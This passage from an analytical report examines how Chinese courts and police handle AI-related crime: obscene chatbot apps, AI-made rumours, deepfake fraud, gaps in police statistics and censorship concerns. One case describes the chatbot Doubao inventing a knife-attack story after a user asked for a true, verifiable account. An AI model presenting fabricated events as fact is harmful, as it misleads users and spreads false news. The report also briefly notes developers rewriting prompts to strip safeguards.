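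The defence has good arguments too. A developer doesn't know what a particular user will ask or what the model will answer, and a model may produce sexual text without any special prompt. How much the prompt contributed is a factual question, which was disputed in the Alien Chat appeal. There is also a legal problem. According to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly digest of the law firm 植德律师事务所, the first court reportedly relied on the interim measures on generative AI to treat "generating" as "making", and held the developers responsible for lacking substantive control over the model. The firm questioned how a court should derive criminal guilt from management duties in departmental rules.

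This reasoning is harder to accept than Yuyao's. If control makes a developer guilty, lack of control should normally help the defence. If courts could convict in both situations, almost any company whose model produces something obscene would be liable. The finding about the rewritten prompts is a much better ground for conviction, because it shows a deliberate act.

"Disseminating" is also an awkward fit because each user talked to the app alone, unlike when someone posts pornography on a public website. The appeal court may have reasoned that sending obscene text to thousands of paying customers is dissemination even if each customer sees only their own, but neither 刘 nor 扬子晚报 reported the court's reasons. Prosecutors could not easily have used the helping offence instead, because an adult who reads obscene text in private generally commits no crime for the developer to help with.

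The old thresholds also fit AI badly. In Yuyao, more than 9,000 obscene still images would be 45 times the basic threshold, enough for ten years or more. The income of about 170,000 yuan was 17 times the threshold, enough for three to ten years, and the court sentenced in that range. In Shanghai, the 3,618 chats were 18 times the threshold, if each counts as one text, which supports the lower range. The membership fees were more than 360 times the threshold, which supports the higher one. The four-year sentence again fits the lower range. 诸张琳, the judge in Yuyao, told 法治日报 that courts should reduce counts inflated by AI's ability to produce in bulk, and should distinguish public spread from closed conversations.

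Under the two cases, a provider that deliberately removes safeguards and charges for the result runs a serious criminal risk. A provider that keeps reasonable filters, which users occasionally get past, should normally face at most an administrative penalty. It is less clear whether a company is criminally liable if it does not alter the model but notices that sexual chats bring in most of its money and does nothing. The Yuyao reasoning probably would not cover such a company, because it did not train the model to produce improper output, but the reported reasoning of the first court in Shanghai might.

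### The gaps that Beijing's police described

高 and colleagues complained that China's AI rules were scattered, mostly low in legal rank, and vague about who was responsible for what. For AI-made rumours, the police still had to rely on general provisions such as defamation, fraud and the helping offence. They found no mature system for testing large models or assessing their criminal risk, and wrote that police use of AI lagged behind criminals' use of it. They proposed a dedicated AI law, clearer liability for developers, providers and users, and new offences where the existing ones were inadequate.

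Labelling has progressed the most since then. The labelling measures came with a compulsory technical standard, which is close to what the authors wanted. The police have added the warning models and the app's AI check, and they now inspect AI services regularly. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) described the July 2026 rules on companion apps as the first aimed at the risks of human-like persuasion. The rules also ban AI romantic partners for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

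Criminal liability has changed less. The draft cybercrime law would add duties for providers, but courts still apply an obscenity threshold from 2004. Detection also remains weak against the most careful offenders. A fraudster who runs an open model on his own computer can leave out the AI-content label, and no company keeps logs of his prompts.

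## What the police's announcements and figures show

Most of what the public knows about the policing of AI crime in China comes from the police. They publish cases and totals to warn people and to show results, so the figures are better evidence of police activity than of how much AI crime there is.

### How the police publish their cases

National totals usually come from press conferences, where the ministry reports results and explains its priorities. At its annual press conference on January 8, 2026, the ministry said that the police had opened 12.8% fewer criminal cases in 2025 than in 2024. It does not give a number for everything it mentions. For example, CCTV's *我国社会稳定态势巩固 公安政务服务效能提升* (2026) lists online rumours among the year's targets but gives no total.

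The Cyber Security Bureau also publishes typical cases to instruct the public and deter imitators. Their topics vary with the season and the government's concerns. On August 10, 2026, during the typhoon season, the bureau published 15 cases of rumours about floods and other disasters, according to Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China's cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026). On August 18 it published 14 cases of rumours about companies, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). On November 24 it published ten cases of rumours made with AI.

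Each entry in the November list, which Xinhuanet took from the bureau's WeChat account, gives a surname, a motive, the false content and the type of action the police took, but not the length of any detention or the size of any fine. Eight of the ten entries use identical words to say that the motive was to seek attention and followers, which looks more like a formula than the result of eight separate inquiries. Below the cases, the bureau printed the relevant articles of the public order law and the Criminal Law.

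Provincial police also publish their own lists, which name local places. Shanxi's network police released five AI-rumour cases on June 3, 2026, which the law firm 植德律师事务所 summarised in its monthly digest. Four were about accidents that never happened: a factory explosion, a stadium fire and two fatal road crashes. In the fifth, a person surnamed Xing sold goods in a livestream using an AI copy of Cheng Li-wun, who chairs Taiwan's Kuomintang party, while Cheng's visit to the mainland was in the news. The bureau's November list seems to include the same case, though it calls Cheng only "a public figure", so adding the lists together would probably count the case twice.

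Local forces also post notices on Weibo and WeChat to announce cases and correct false stories, and fact-checkers use these accounts to test whether a supposed police notice is real. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, searched for one such notice on the Weibo account of the police in Hangzhou's Xihu district and did not find it. But the account's latest notice dated from October 2024, so this was weak evidence on its own, and Annie Lab made other checks. Shanghai's network police also use their accounts to take tip-offs by private message, according to CCTV's *一句不实言论让茶饮企业深陷舆论风暴* (2026).

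### The main totals

On August 10, 2023, Sun Jinfeng, a senior official in the bureau, announced the results of a special campaign against fraud that used face-swapping technology. The police had solved 79 cases and arrested 515 people, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police arrest 515 suspects for deep-fake fraud* (2023). "Arrested" probably means the police had caught them, not that prosecutors had approved formal arrest. Sun presented the campaign as part of a wider effort against the theft of personal information, which makes many other crimes possible.

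The ministry gave its main total for AI-made rumours on July 24, 2026. The police handled more than 170 cases and dealt with more than 190 people in the first half of the year, 王 reported.

| Category | Period | Cases | People | People per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swap fraud | Campaign announced August 2023 | 79 | 515 | 6.5 |
| Personal information violations | Three years to August 2023 | 36,000 | 64,000 | 1.8 |
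| Rumours about companies, Shanghai only | January to mid-March 2026 | 23 | 38 | 1.7 |
| AI-made rumours | First half of 2026 | Over 170 | Over 190 | About 1.1 |

Face-swap fraud usually takes several people to obtain photographs and contact details, run the software, talk to the victim, supply bank accounts and move the money. *Nation ups ante against telecom fraud* (Yang, 2026) reports that Zhang Ming, a ministry spokesperson, described fraud groups whose leaders direct people in China to develop apps, attract victims and launder money. By contrast, one person with a phone can spread a rumour. The ten cases in the bureau's November list involve 11 people, almost the same ratio of people to cases as in the national total. The averages are still rough, because one gang of a hundred people would account for a fifth of the suspects in the 2023 campaign.

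The two AI totals cannot show whether the number of cases or offenders rose or fell between 2023 and 2026, because the first counts frauds in a campaign of unstated length and the second counts rumours over six months. The 190 people also include those who received only an administrative penalty. Identifying a trend would require figures for the same category in two periods, for example a further count of AI-made rumours for the second half of 2026.

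Chinese police solved 258,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2025 (Yang, 2026, *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged*). The 79 face-swap cases equal about 0.03% of that total, but this is not an estimate of AI's share, because the face-swap cases come from an earlier period and investigators may never have checked many ordinary frauds for AI.

The ministry has repeatedly named AI as a tool of fraud, but it appears never to have published the share of cases that involved AI. It does publish shares for other methods. Zhu Lei, a deputy director of the Criminal Investigation Bureau, said in June 2026 that 66% of cases began with fraudsters luring people through social media, livestreams, games and similar platforms. AI use is probably harder to count, because victims know which app the fraudster used but often cannot tell whether a face was synthetic.

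In February 2026 Yang said the authorities had frozen 217.07 billion yuan in suspected fraud money in 2025. In June Yang gave the same sum for the period "since 2025". The authorities surely froze some money in the months between, so the later report probably repeated the annual figure but described the period less precisely.

### What the figures leave out

The ministry has not defined an AI-rumour case. The term could cover a fully synthetic video, a chatbot-written article, or a real photograph retouched with AI. In one of the August cases about companies, a man in Yangzhou falsely claimed that a carmaker's genuine video was AI-generated. His rumour was about AI but not made with it, so it is unclear whether the police would count it as an AI-rumour case.

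The 170 cases also have no comparison figure, because the ministry did not say how many rumour cases the police handled in total or how many suspected AI rumours they looked into. For AI services, it gave both inspections and enforcement actions, so a rate can be calculated. The rumour case count also depends on police effort. In all five Shanxi cases, network police found the content during their own work, so a force that patrols more will report more cases even if the number of rumours stays the same.

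The lists don't explain why similar acts were treated differently. A man in Shenzhen received an administrative penalty for using AI to alter official typhoon safety notices, although the police said his posts had affected disaster relief. A person surnamed Wu, whose AI video showed a Guangzhou night market under deep water, is under criminal compulsory measures. So is Han, who posted AI images of himself in police uniform, but Huang received only an administrative penalty for inventing police officers. There may be good reasons for the differences, such as the size of the audience or a previous offence.

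The police figures also leave out dropped cases and successful appeals. The police announce a case when they act, often long before prosecutors or a court have looked at it. For example, Beijing police detained Liu Hu, an investigative journalist, in August 2013 and held him for almost a year before releasing him on bail. In September 2015 prosecutors decided not to charge him with defamation, according to the timeline in Caixin Global's *Prominent Chinese Journalist Liu Hu Detained by Police in Chengdu* (2026). A police total from 2013 could have included him as a suspect, and nobody would normally revise it two years later. The ministry has not said how many people challenged their penalties for AI rumours or how many won.

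### The official case against rumours

The police argue that false stories cause panic, get in the way of emergency work and harm the people and companies they are about. The November list includes an AI video of the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie, a famous tourist site, breaking apart while people fled. Another post on the list falsely reported a norovirus outbreak and school closures in four provinces. A third claimed that someone had swapped a student's university entrance exam papers, but the student and the events were both invented.

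False official notices can do particular damage. In Qingyuan, a person named Yang used AI to make false notices announcing school and business closures during floods, and shared them on WeChat. Parents can't easily check such a notice in a storm, and after a few false ones they may ignore a real one.

The harm to companies is mostly to their reputation and sales. In Hechi, a man surnamed Yu made AI videos of a crash involving a branded car and the head of a company. Xinhua reported that most people in the August list of company cases received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges.

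Punishment is easiest to defend when someone knowingly invents a disaster that people could act on. The case of Dong, a woman in Shehong, Sichuan, is less clear. She asked the chatbot Doubao for a recent story of bravery that was "true and based on verifiable evidence", with a sensational headline. Doubao made up a knife attack, and she posted it. *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* (Jiang, 2026) reported that she had earned 15 yuan (about $2) from nearly a year of such posts.

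The police said Dong believed that AI-generated content was truthful. The public order law punishes people who "intentionally" spread rumours, so a sincere mistake does not seem to qualify. The police called her conduct reckless and pointed out that she had mass-produced sensational stories for money. That is a fair criticism, but the law requires intent, not just carelessness. Jiang's report does not give the article of law or the size of the penalty.

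### Censorship and the political police

Critics object that the police who pursue fake flood reports also help to enforce political censorship. *Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China* (Green, Sprott and colleagues, 2024), a study for a commission that advises the US Congress, found that the Party's propaganda department, the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Public Security and the industry ministry share control of censorship, with overlapping powers. Platforms do most of the daily deletion themselves to avoid penalties, and the police add the threat of detention.

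Police action against posts also affects far more people than the case totals suggest. CCTV reported that in an early 2026 operation against rumours about companies, Shanghai police dealt with 38 people, removed more than 3,000 posts, and muted or closed more than 210 accounts. The totals do not include people whose posts were removed, some of whom may never have learned why.

The network police are separate from the ministry's First Bureau, the Political Security Protection Bureau, which handles domestic political spying. *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei, 2024) describes that bureau's work using local yearbooks and police textbooks. Its local units recruit informants and investigate protest leaders, unregistered religious groups, foreign NGOs and others whom the Party considers a threat. From only a few local figures, Pei estimated that these units have 60,000 to 100,000 officers, or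 3–5% of the police. The network police start from online content and computer systems. The two forces could work on the same case, for instance if network police traced an anonymous critic for their political colleagues.

Public notices often name only the city's police, so it is usually unclear which branch handled a political case. The examples critics cite are therefore better evidence about the police and the law in general than about the network police. None of the examples below involves AI.

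On February 1, 2026, police in Chengdu detained Liu Hu again, along with a colleague, Wu Yingjiao, three days after the two published an article accusing a local official of corruption. The police said they were investigating them for "making false accusations" and "illegal business operations", according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026), which called for their release. Staff at the detention centre turned their lawyers away on February 3, though Liu's lawyer saw him the next day, according to *China*, a statement by Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD). CHRD argued that the authorities should investigate the corruption claims instead. If the article was false, the official had a real grievance, but the police detained the two before any public inquiry had tested their claims.

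Shanghai police took criminal compulsory measures in late January 2026 against Ren, a blogger with a large following. He had written that high-caffeine drinks, including those of the tea chain Chagee, were "skirting the edges of being a quasi-drug", according to The East is Read's *The Caffeine Crisis*. Chagee's shares fell as much as 14% in a day before closing about 2.5% down. Ren told the police he had relied on a dietary guideline of 400 milligrams of caffeine a day, which he thought two or three cups could exceed.

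The police collected test reports and certificates showing that the drinks met food safety standards. These documents do not address Ren's calculation, because a legal drink can still contain a lot of caffeine. Shanghai's anti-drug office replied to him more directly, explaining that China's drug controls cover high-purity caffeine for non-food uses and not the caffeine naturally present in tea. The police also said that Ren later boasted that he had started a controversy on purpose and softened his claim once it was trending. If so, he was acting in bad faith, but "skirting the edges" is still closer to an exaggerated opinion than to a fake video of a collapsing bridge. The case was still under investigation in mid-March.

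Also in January 2026, a court sentenced the essayist Min Liangchen to three years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". The authorities said his critical articles had "fabricated false information" and defamed the political system and its leaders, according to Dui Hua's *Elder Li Yingqiang Charged With Inciting Subversion After Church Crackdown*. Min appealed. Another case involved a false claim that did no obvious harm. Police in Xi'an once announced the arrest of a woman for a video that said it was snowing in the city, China Digital Times reported.

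The best-known example of a true warning came from Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan. On December 30, 2019, he told colleagues in a private chat group about patients with an illness like SARS. Police at a local station made him sign a reprimand for spreading untrue statements. He was right about the danger, although he had one detail wrong, since the illness was caused by a new coronavirus and was not SARS itself. Li died of Covid-19 in February 2020. The next month, after the central authorities investigated, Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand and apologised. The state later praised him, but in February 2026 censors deleted articles marking the sixth anniversary of his death, according to the group Human Rights in China (HRIC).
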